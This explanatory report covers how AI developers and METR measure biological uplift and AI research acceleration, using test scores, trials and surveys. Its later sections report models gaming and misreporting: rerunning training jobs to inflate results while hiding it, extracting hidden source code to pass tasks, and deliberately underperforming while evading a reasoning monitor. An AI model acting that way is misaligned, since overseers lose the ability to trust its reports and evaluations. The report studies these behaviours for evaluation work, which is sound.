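The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tried to estimate the effects of the two steps. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported that the training delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought this estimate was slightly too low. The effect is small because other research continues during the delay. The 14-day wait would push back dangerous capabilities further if it stayed in force throughout the rapid acceleration that the group expects. *A 60-day waiting period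 would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the group's model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
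| 60 days (60 to 90 in Lifland's estimates) | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions, and those for the longer wait are based on the generous assumption that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. Gould and Bostock explain that the effect is so limited because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

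Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, harshly criticized the 14 days. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50, but now thought 85 was more accurate. The two men are measuring different things, since six weeks could be a lot to concede to a competitor and still add very little time for safety research. Investors did not seem alarmed about the competition, since Anthropic's shares rose on the news, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

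### Biology's lead, and what a published model would lose

Concern about biological uplift still led to restrictions first, thirteen months before concern about AI research did. Anthropic's declaration on AI research came eighteen months after its first biological safeguards. The date of a declaration is a poor guide to when a company began to worry, particularly for AI research, where Anthropic acted on a harm that its threshold does not measure.

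Neither the Fable 5 safeguards nor the 14-day wait could restrict how others use published weights. Anthropic runs the safeguards itself, as it does its biological classifiers, and the wait is a rule for its own staff. If it published a model's weights, any other laboratory could use the model for capabilities research the same day. Anthropic could wait two weeks before publishing the weights, but it could not control how they were used afterward.

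Publishing the weights would also cause the harm Anthropic cited as its reason in June, because developers without matching safeguards would get the model's full help. Unlike sabotage from the inside, this harm depends on outsiders having access to the model. A developer that shares Anthropic's worry therefore has a reason to keep a model's weights private even if the model is well below its research threshold.

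## Controlled tests of biological and AI research ability

In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra High in biology and below High in AI research. It based these ratings largely on tests in which the model answers set questions or works on set tasks. OpenAI compares each score with a level it has chosen as a sign that the model may be at the threshold. The tests measure something narrower than the thresholds cover. For example, a biology test measures what the model knows, while the threshold concerns what a novice could do with the model's help.

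### Question tests for the lower biological tier

OpenAI thinks one of the main obstacles for a novice is laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting and the tacit knowledge that comes only from doing the work. All four of its lower-tier tests therefore concern laboratory problems.

The largest is a virology troubleshooting test from SecureBio. Each of its 322 questions describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements about it. The model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones, so someone who was sure about three statements out of four and guessed the last would still fail half the time. The 36 virology experts SecureBio recruited averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set its mark at 31%, roughly the score that only one expert in five would beat, and Astra scored 55.78%.

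ProtocolQA has 108 questions about well-known published protocols, each containing a glaring error. The model is given the experiment's outcome and has to write a fix, with no answer choices to pick from. TroubleshootingBench is similar, but scientists wrote its 156 questions from procedures they had used themselves, so the answers are not online. The tacit knowledge test, which OpenAI built with Gryphon Scientific, has 60 multiple-choice questions that should be obscure to anyone outside the field.

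| Test | Expert comparison | OpenAI's mark | Astra's score | Astra's score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 36 virology experts | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 19 scientists with PhDs | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge | Experts' most common answers | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 12 experts with PhDs | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

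The last column gives the score when every refusal is counted as a correct answer, which is an upper bound on the model's knowledge. OpenAI calculates it because its models are trained to refuse some questions that could help an attacker as well as a legitimate researcher, and counting those refusals as wrong can understate what a model knows.

The adjustment changes the result only for the tacit knowledge test. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly, and OpenAI counted the 16 it refused as correct too, which raised its score to 54. In its own tests, SecureBio leaves refused questions out. By that method Astra would score 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is still above the mark. That assumes it would have done as well on the questions it refused as on the ones it answered, and the refused questions may well be harder.

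The adjusted scores are more relevant to a decision about publishing weights, because further training by whoever downloads the model may remove its refusals.

Astra scored below the mark on ProtocolQA even with the adjustment, which is odd because that test uses famous protocols with glaring errors. But experts also found ProtocolQA easier, and the mark is harder to reach when experts do well because it depends on the best of them. Astra's unadjusted score was only seven points lower on ProtocolQA than on TroubleshootingBench, while the mark was almost eighteen points higher.

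All of these scores compare the model with people who have doctorates or similar training. They are a reasonable test of whether a model has knowledge that a novice lacks, but they don't measure whether the novice could get that knowledge from the model and use it.

### Design tests for the upper tier

OpenAI's tests for its Critical tier in biology measure whether a model can predict how biological molecules and viruses will behave. Accurate predictions would reduce the trial and error needed to design something new. The tests are proxies, and OpenAI chose subjects not closely related to any weapon, such as a well-studied human protein and viruses that infect only bacteria. Three of the four tests are new and use unpublished laboratory results, so a model cannot have memorised the answers.

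| What the model predicts | Measure | OpenAI's mark | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a viral shell package | Rank correlation with the real results | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How small changes affect a human protein | Share of the variation explained | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Which cells certain bat viruses can enter | Composite score | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations appear in a bacterial virus and its host's DNA | Prediction error (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

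For this tier, OpenAI also tested a version of Astra trained to help without refusing. The table gives the better result where OpenAI reported two.

Astra came closest to the mark on the viral shell test. It covered about three quarters of the distance to the mark from 0.288, the score of a simple method based on an openly available protein model. But GPT-5.6 Sol had come just as far two months earlier, with a score of 0.529. Although Astra was much better than Sol at hacking, the two were also almost level on the cell entry test, and Astra was clearly ahead only on the human protein test, where it scored 0.40 to Sol's 0.30.

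The new marks are less firmly grounded than those for the lower tier because they aren't based on the scores of people who took the same test. OpenAI set them after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and said that setting them was difficult. In SecureBio's tests, the version of Astra without refusals reproduced biological AI models from published papers at 83% of their original performance, compared with 69% for Sol. Two versions of Astra were also the first models SecureBio had tested that could design plausible proteins within its limits on time and computing. The scores support OpenAI's view that Astra was below Critical, but the uncertain marks and SecureBio's results make that conclusion less certain than Astra's failure on all four tests might suggest.

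### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Laboratory trials with novices measure uplift directly, but they are expensive. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), most public studies with human participants had tested planning and information lookup on paper. The few trials of hands-on work, including one by Anthropic in 2025, were short or had at most ten participants.

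Their study was much larger. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks from late June 2025, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked on five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks began with measuring small volumes of liquid and included growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus for laboratory use. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, and they had to work out for themselves which materials they needed.

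The trial randomly gave 77 participants access to language models as well as the internet, and 76 access to the internet alone. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The models had no safety classifiers and included Anthropic's Opus 4 series and OpenAI's o3, a close relative of ChatGPT agent. Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent had both triggered precautions that summer.

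The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain.

Some of the secondary results favoured the group with models. In growing cells, 68.8% of that group succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, and they finished about six days sooner. That difference fell just short of statistical significance, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. When Hong and colleagues split the work into 22 steps, the group with models was ahead on 21. They also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that the models lowered the chance of success, to 2.62.

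The trial's weakness is that so few people completed the central tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to do so. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It would have missed a tripling of the odds about a quarter of the time.

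These results support the 2025 decisions as precautions. Anthropic and OpenAI had said that they could not rule out meaningful help to novices, and the largest public trial so far could not rule out a doubling. But the results also make it less likely that the models had reached the threshold. If Opus 4 had turned beginners into competent virologists, five or eight weeks in a stocked laboratory would have been enough to show it, and 95% of the people who had the model did not finish.

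The trial may also have underestimated what a determined attacker could do. Its participants had four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of the group with models never uploaded an image to one. Participants could not study at home or ask anyone for help. On the other hand, they did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project, and some of the tasks were simplified. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

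The result also covers only models from mid-2025. OpenAI thinks further laboratory trials might change its conclusion about Astra. A trial with newer models might confirm what OpenAI has assumed as a precaution, or it might show that models with high scores on virology questions still give novices little help.

### Why question tests can overstate practical help

Experts wrote the questions in tests like SecureBio's, and they supplied much of the expertise by using the right technical terms and including only the details that matter. A novice whose cells are dying may not know which detail to report. A novice may also spend a week acting on a wrong answer that an expert would often notice. In the trial, models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. Participants with models made their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but were no more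 likely to request the right ones.

Some of the skill is also hard to put into words. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Over the weeks, people with models came to think the models had helped them less, while people without them became more convinced they were missing out. Participants who used the models more were not more successful at growing cells.

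Hong and colleagues offer another explanation, that the models had the knowledge but participants were bad at extracting it. If novices are limited by physical skill, better models may raise scores for years without making novices much more dangerous. If they are limited by prompting, a model that asks good questions, looks at photographs without being told to and notices mistakes could close much of the gap quickly. The trial cannot separate the two explanations.

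Both fit the view of the specialists who tried ChatGPT agent in 2025, who thought it would mostly help people with laboratory experience. Such people can ask a precise question and recognise a bad answer.

### AI research tasks with a fixed goal

Tests of AI research have an advantage over biology tests because the model can do the real work and a computer can check the result. OpenAI's most realistic test uses 41 bugs from its own research experiments, which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 32 of them (78.05%), clearly more than GPT-5.6 Sol but below OpenAI's mark for High.

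That shortfall is hard to interpret. The test includes only bugs that OpenAI's staff eventually solved, so the staff as a whole score 100% by design. A single mid-career engineer, OpenAI's standard for High, might well do worse than Astra on the full set. But debugging is only one part of an engineer's job, and OpenAI chose it because it expected progress to show up there early.

OpenAI's other research tests cover writing fast low-level code for its own hardware, improving small open models after their initial training, and data science competitions. In another test, the model gets one graphics chip and code that trains a small language model, and has to cut the training time needed to reach a target quality. The score is the share of the original time saved. The best human solution scores 72.38%, which makes training about 3.6 times as fast. Astra did better than Sol, but OpenAI pointed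 out that success with a small training setup does not show that a model could plan and run training at the frontier.

*When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic uses a similar test, in which the model speeds up training code, with every model it releases. Claude Opus 4 made the code run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup, so in eleven months the models went from slightly below a day's skilled human work to far above it. A person with several weeks might get well past fourfold, so the comparison does not mean that Mythos Preview is thirteen times as good as an engineer.

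The two companies' scores are not directly comparable, because the tests start from different code and slow code is easier to speed up. The choice of scale also affects how large a gain looks. On OpenAI's scale, a threefold speedup would score 67% and a 52-fold speedup 98%, a difference of only 31 percentage points.

Anthropic has also had Claude work on a whole research problem, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Success is measured by how much of the gap is closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not carry over cleanly to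 models of the size Anthropic sells.

Each of these tasks has a numerical score to improve. A model can try something, check the score and try again, hundreds of times if necessary. Much AI research consists of such work, and the best models now do this part better than skilled people.

### Choosing experiments and inventing methods

Researchers often call the other part of research ability "taste", which includes picking problems, choosing which experiments to run and knowing what to conclude from them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured the second of these skills with eight AI research tasks. The model under test acted as a researcher who could describe experiments but not write any code, and a second model, the same one each time, carried them out. A model that was good at programming but had bad ideas would therefore score badly.

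Twenty-four recruits who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford did the tasks under the same conditions, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. Everyone had 40 hours on a single high-end chip. If the expert needed all 40 hours to reach a result and the model reached it in 20, the model scored 2.

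Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a wide 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37 because there were only eight tasks and the results varied greatly between them. Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single score. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before. The quality of the final result, regardless of how quickly a model reached it, doubled about every fifteen months and did not accelerate in the same way.

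Opus 5.5 also cost only $282 per attempt, against $9,123 for an expert, so a company could afford to run it many times. But the tasks favor the models because each comes with a fast and reliable score. Jaffe and Sherburn removed the scoring from four of the tasks and retested two older models. The models' efficiency relative to the experts fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. The experts had been able to use the scoring, so a fair comparison would be more favorable to the models.

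In the transcripts, people were still better than Claude Fable 5.1 at telling real improvements from random variation. The people who made the strongest attempts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check a result.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the solutions by originality. Most combined known techniques or adjusted their settings, a few meaningfully changed a technique, and none contained a new one. None of the human solutions did either. Forty hours on one chip may be too little to invent a technique, or the tasks may not reward invention.

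*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether models can invent a better training method. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method to beat and 3,000 hours of chip time each. It compared their results with a recent technique from a paper by human researchers that neither model had seen. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain. This fell to 15% after Epoch corrected for the method slowing down training and excluded improvements outside the rules. Even that 15% seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method made no real improvement.

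Both models hid their poor performance by rerunning nearly identical training jobs until random variation produced a better number. Their reasoning shows they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol did not mention them. If an organisation has to check every result its automated researchers report, they will speed up its work much less than the number of results suggests.

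The test covers a single paper and compares models against a published success, which most people trying to invent a training method presumably fail to match. Still, the paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, and neither could fully reproduce its results. This suggests that models have trouble carrying out difficult ideas as well as coming up with them.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* presents early evidence from two case studies that Kirgis and colleagues ran in July 2026. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing, then had the papers' own authors grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the graders rejected both results. The graders may have been strict because they had already answered the questions their own way, but they were also the people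 best placed to spot a superficial answer.

Smaller tests of judgment give similar results. An Anthropic benchmark asks models to pick which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers preferred. Across 92 pairs, Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and Anthropic estimates that another researcher would agree 77% of the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had models design new evaluations in the autumn of 2026, and that its staff considered none of them useful.

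An Anthropic result suggests that models' judgment is improving too. Anthropic had models suggest the next step at 129 points in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred the suggestion of the best model of November 2025 to the researcher's choice 51% of the time. By April 2026 this had risen to 64%. Because Anthropic picked moments where the researcher had gone wrong, the result shows progress between models but is weak evidence that they have better judgment than people.

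### How much the missing abilities matter

Neither the biology tests nor the AI research tests match their thresholds, but they differ from them in different ways. A novice must get every step right, so one thing the model cannot teach may stop him, whereas a research company can use the model where it performs well and leave the other steps to its staff.

Anthropic makes this argument about itself. It says that most progress is incremental and comes from scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it, while brilliant new ideas arrive years apart. It also says that even if Claude never acquired good research taste, each researcher could direct far more work than before. If this is right, a model could fail Epoch's test completely and still help to double the pace of progress, which is one condition for meeting Anthropic's research threshold. It could not meet the alternative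 condition of replacing all of Anthropic's research staff.

The opposing view is that the work left to people will become the bottleneck. If models produce experiments ten times as fast but people have to choose among them and check for inflated results, the company speeds up much less than tenfold. Jaffe and Sherburn note that their own trend may also slow, because progress has come from tuning known techniques and may later require new ones.

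Tests on individual tasks cannot settle how far AI has automated or sped up AI research, because that depends on how the tasks fit together inside a company. When METR (2026) examined Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it used five research tasks as evidence on whether AI was dramatically speeding up work at Anthropic, and stated that it was not trying to verify any threshold in the company's policy. In October, Owen and Bye wrote that AI was "far from automating AI R&D". A month later, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's investigation of Anthropic's own research that the company had already crossed its threshold for acceleration. The last two claims are compatible, because AI is much closer to doubling the speed of research than to automating it.

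Test scores therefore probably make the lower biological threshold look nearer than it is, and Anthropic's research threshold look further away than it is.

### Tests that models have outgrown

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which model is better. This can happen quickly. Anthropic reports that on SWE-bench, a standard test of software engineering, models went from scores in the low single digits to saturation in two years. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research from its code and data, models went from a success rate of about 20% to saturation in fifteen months.

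Saturation most weakens verdicts that a threshold has not been reached. Such a verdict requires the model to fail a test that any model at the threshold would pass. If the model passes, its ability could be anywhere from just above the level of the test to far above the threshold. The developer can then build a harder test or rely on the judgment of people who have a product to release.

OpenAI has had to replace tests in both areas. It suspects that two of its four current tests for the lower biological tier, TroubleshootingBench and the tacit knowledge test, are close to saturation. If it retires them, two will remain, one that Astra passed easily and one that it failed. OpenAI introduced its current AI research tests in July 2026, after models saturated one of the old tests and a review found unsolvable questions in another.

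New tests have no history, so nobody knows how an earlier model that turned out to be harmless would have scored on them. A developer could also, in principle, keep raising the threshold as its models improve. OpenAI's change to its upper-tier biology tests does not fit that pattern, because Astra was failing both of the tests that OpenAI retired. It scored 0% on one, against a threshold of 30%, and 11% on the other, against a threshold of 90%. OpenAI had better reasons to retire them, since early versions of the model had worked out part of the answer to one from a variable name in the test environment, and the other compared designs with a computer prediction that might itself be wrong.

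Cheating by models has become a serious obstacle in research tests. When METR (2026) tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, the result depended heavily on how it scored the model's attempts to cheat. METR detected such attempts more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Counting such attempts as successes exaggerates the model's skill, but Sol might have completed some of these tasks honestly, so counting them as failures may understate that skill.

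A model could also score too low on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, though the same monitor had caught nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI did not report that Astra had underperformed in its biology or research tests, but concluded that it probably could not catch a model that did so covertly. This weakens every conclusion that rests on a low score, including those about the upper biological tier.

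METR has responded to saturation by adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents this update, but its title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Long tasks cost more to run, and METR also needs people to do them to find out how difficult they are. Experts have to grade answers by hand when a computer can't check them. As models take on work that would take a person weeks, a thorough test may take longer than the few weeks between a model's completion and its release. METR, for example, had ten business days with Opus 5.5.

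## What AI companies observe in their own research

Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI use their own models every day, so both companies can directly observe how research tasks fit together inside a company. Both have published figures from this use. The figures suggest that in 2026 the threshold for AI research automation was closer than the companies' conclusions about individual models implied. But most of the figures measure how much work the models do rather than how much they speed up research.

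### Shares of code and hours of agent work

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

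OpenAI published its own figures that month. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*. It was also running more experiments per researcher than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. OpenAI said it had met a goal, set the previous autumn, to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks when a person directs it. It hopes to have a system that sets its own research questions by March 2028. An intern is less capable than the mid-career engineer in OpenAI's High threshold, so the company could meet the intern goal and still rate Astra below High.

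The share of code that Claude writes does not measure how much faster the work gets done. It would still be 80% if Anthropic's engineers had shipped exactly what they would have shipped without Claude. The eightfold rise in code per engineer is more informative, but code can be longer than necessary, and Anthropic thinks the figure almost certainly overstates the true gain. Some of the extra code is also work that nobody would have done before. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. Without Claude, the company would probably have left the errors unfixed, so the fixes did not save it four years of research.

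Hours of agent work have a different flaw, because they measure effort rather than results. An agent that took twice as long over the same task would raise OpenAI's ratio, and so would one that failed three times before it succeeded. Kahn describes the 3.1 days as research output, but OpenAI itself refers to effort. The ratio also hides wide variation among researchers. In mid-August the median researcher at OpenAI spent more than $600 a day on computing for agents, and researchers at the 90th percentile spent more than $7,000. A minority of heavy users may therefore account for most of the agent hours, and the typical researcher's work may have changed much less.

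Even a real speed-up in coding speeds up research as a whole by less, because coding is only part of the work. Suppose a researcher spends 40% of her time coding and the rest choosing experiments, waiting for them to finish and interpreting the results. If AI makes her coding ten times faster, a project that used to take 100 hours now takes 60 + 4 = 64, so she works about 1.6 times as fast. If the coding took no time at all, the project would still take 60 hours, and she would work only about 1.7 times as fast. To double her overall speed, AI would have to make about 56% of her work ten times faster.

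The example assumes that she does the same work as before. In practice she would probably run more experiments, since each now takes less effort to set up. The extra experiments might make her more productive than calculated, or they might only add to her workload.

### The survey behind "very low"

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was "very low", relying mainly on the opinions of its staff because its tests had stopped being useful. Claude Opus 4.6 had scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal set of research tests. On another set it scored 0.613, above the 0.6 threshold below which Anthropic could rule out that a model was equivalent to an entry-level researcher. The company also tracked how fast its models were improving. The pace looked steady, but Anthropic had little confidence in that estimate.

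Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether Opus 4.6, given better tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model act as an agent), was more likely than not to be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. It reported that none of them thought so. They said the model could not manage itself through a week of loosely defined work, did not know enough about the company to set priorities, lacked taste, and was poor at revising a plan when it learned something new. They estimated that it raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or twice the output.

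METR concluded that this evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. One of the main objections in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* was that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so people who put the chance at 1% and people who put it at 45% had to choose the same answer. To call a risk very low, a company has to be able to distinguish between those estimates. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%.

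METR also criticised how Anthropic conducted the survey. Anthropic told staff that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling the company's next safety level in or out, and the heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic then messaged the five of the 16 respondents who had at first given answers other than "unlikely", and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but it thought people might feel more need to reassure in a conversation than on a form. Its own randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity had also left it sceptical that people judge such effects accurately.

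METR's most far-reaching objection was that Anthropic had asked about the wrong thing. AI could speed up progress dramatically without fully replacing anyone, for example if models did the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction. Anthropic had switched its policy to a threshold based on the pace of progress before it published the risk report, but the survey predated the change.

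METR also wrote an updated review that allowed for corrections it expected Anthropic to make, and it dropped two objections. The first was that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. One of the five staff had never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not say. The second, a minor one, was that Anthropic had left out the word "modest" from the survey's question about "modest" improvements to scaffolding. METR kept its other objections and still considered the evidence inadequate.

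METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a field of science. METR wrote that, based on Anthropic's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review but did not use it.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

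Doubling researchers' speed does not double the pace of AI progress, because progress also depends on chips. Cotra explains the difference in two steps, which are easiest to follow using Anthropic's example of a normal year, when training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple.

Doubling the pace means growth by a factor of 81 in a year instead of 9. If compute still grows only threefold, better algorithms have to provide the remaining factor of 27, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and chips for experiments, and Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally. Under that assumption, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of the researchers' speed, as long as the supply of chips for experiments keeps growing as before. Researchers would therefore have to work nine times as fast to triple the pace.

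The table shows the results of this calculation for several estimates. The March figure comes from a poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, who compared their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI.

| Estimate | Speed of researchers | Pace of algorithmic progress | Overall pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coding example above | 1.6× | 1.25× | 1.1× |
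| Survey of 16 staff, February 2026 (median) | 2× | 1.4× | 1.2× |
| Poll of 130 staff, March 2026 (median) | 4× | 2× | 1.5× |
| Needed to double the pace | 9× | 3× | 2× |
| Informal staff reports, autumn 2026 | 12× | 3.5× | 2.2× |

The staff figures are people's impressions of their own output, and Anthropic thought the true gain in March was somewhat lower than the poll suggested. The calculation also doesn't account for good ideas becoming harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra allows for this by raising the required speed-up to about tenfold, though she calls the figure very uncertain.

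Still, the arithmetic explains how Anthropic could find in spring that staff were producing several times as much and yet judge that progress had not doubled. *Autonomy Threat Models*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, records Anthropic's argument. By then the curve of its models' scores had steepened by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3, but Anthropic attributed this to advances by its human researchers.

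### The August report and METR's investigation

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covered its models up to 15 July. According to Benzinga (2026), the company found that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not twice as fast. Anthropic was less confident about this than before, because its most concrete tests no longer captured further improvement.

A private version of the report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

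In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the threshold by then. Both can be true because Anthropic treats the threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress, as an early warning. As Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic is mainly concerned about much faster progress. In that scenario, effective scale grows between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold within a year, compared with 81-fold if the pace doubles.

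If Anthropic had applied the same precautionary standard to AI research that it applied to Claude Opus 4 in biology, a plausible doubling would have been enough for it to treat the research threshold as reached in August. In an early November filing for its stock market listing, Cotra notes, Anthropic still wrote only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an eleven-week study that METR conducted inside Anthropic, ending in late October. METR's staff, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

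The main published measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different ways of analysing the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or that other developers may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

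*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. That is less than a doubling, but it would not keep Anthropic below its threshold, which requires only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of a doubling.

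Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers. The index alone cannot show what caused the faster progress of late 2025, and METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed.

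*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes two points that support METR's conclusion. METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, and the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models do not fit the alternative explanation that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Public models alone could not rule out that explanation, so the best evidence that the threshold was near came from models the public could not use. Anthropic was probably close to a doubling by the summer of 2026, and may have passed it, although its published assessments of individual models still put them below the threshold.

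### What still separates the models from a researcher

Anthropic is further from the other condition that would meet its research threshold, a model that could replace its whole research staff. In August it introduced CoBench, which tests whether a model can find the root causes of problems from Anthropic's own work that people had already solved. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its researchers would score about 85%. Claude Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an internal model called Model 2 scored 62.8%. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic did not plan to release Model 2. The test leaves out problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably, so Model 2's score understates how much of the everyday work it can do.

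Staff opinion has moved in the same direction. In April, one of 18 people surveyed thought Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher. By August, Mowshowitz writes, substantial numbers of engineers thought models might fully replace junior employees within several months. These surveys share some of the weaknesses METR found in the February survey, but the change between them is harder to dismiss than any single result.

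The remaining failures mostly concern judgment and verification. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks at Anthropic rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. Another Claude model judged the sessions and counted one as a success only if Claude clearly finished the task without needing correction. Staff surveyed in April said the main gaps included verification, taste, managing ambiguous tasks and understanding the organisation's priorities.

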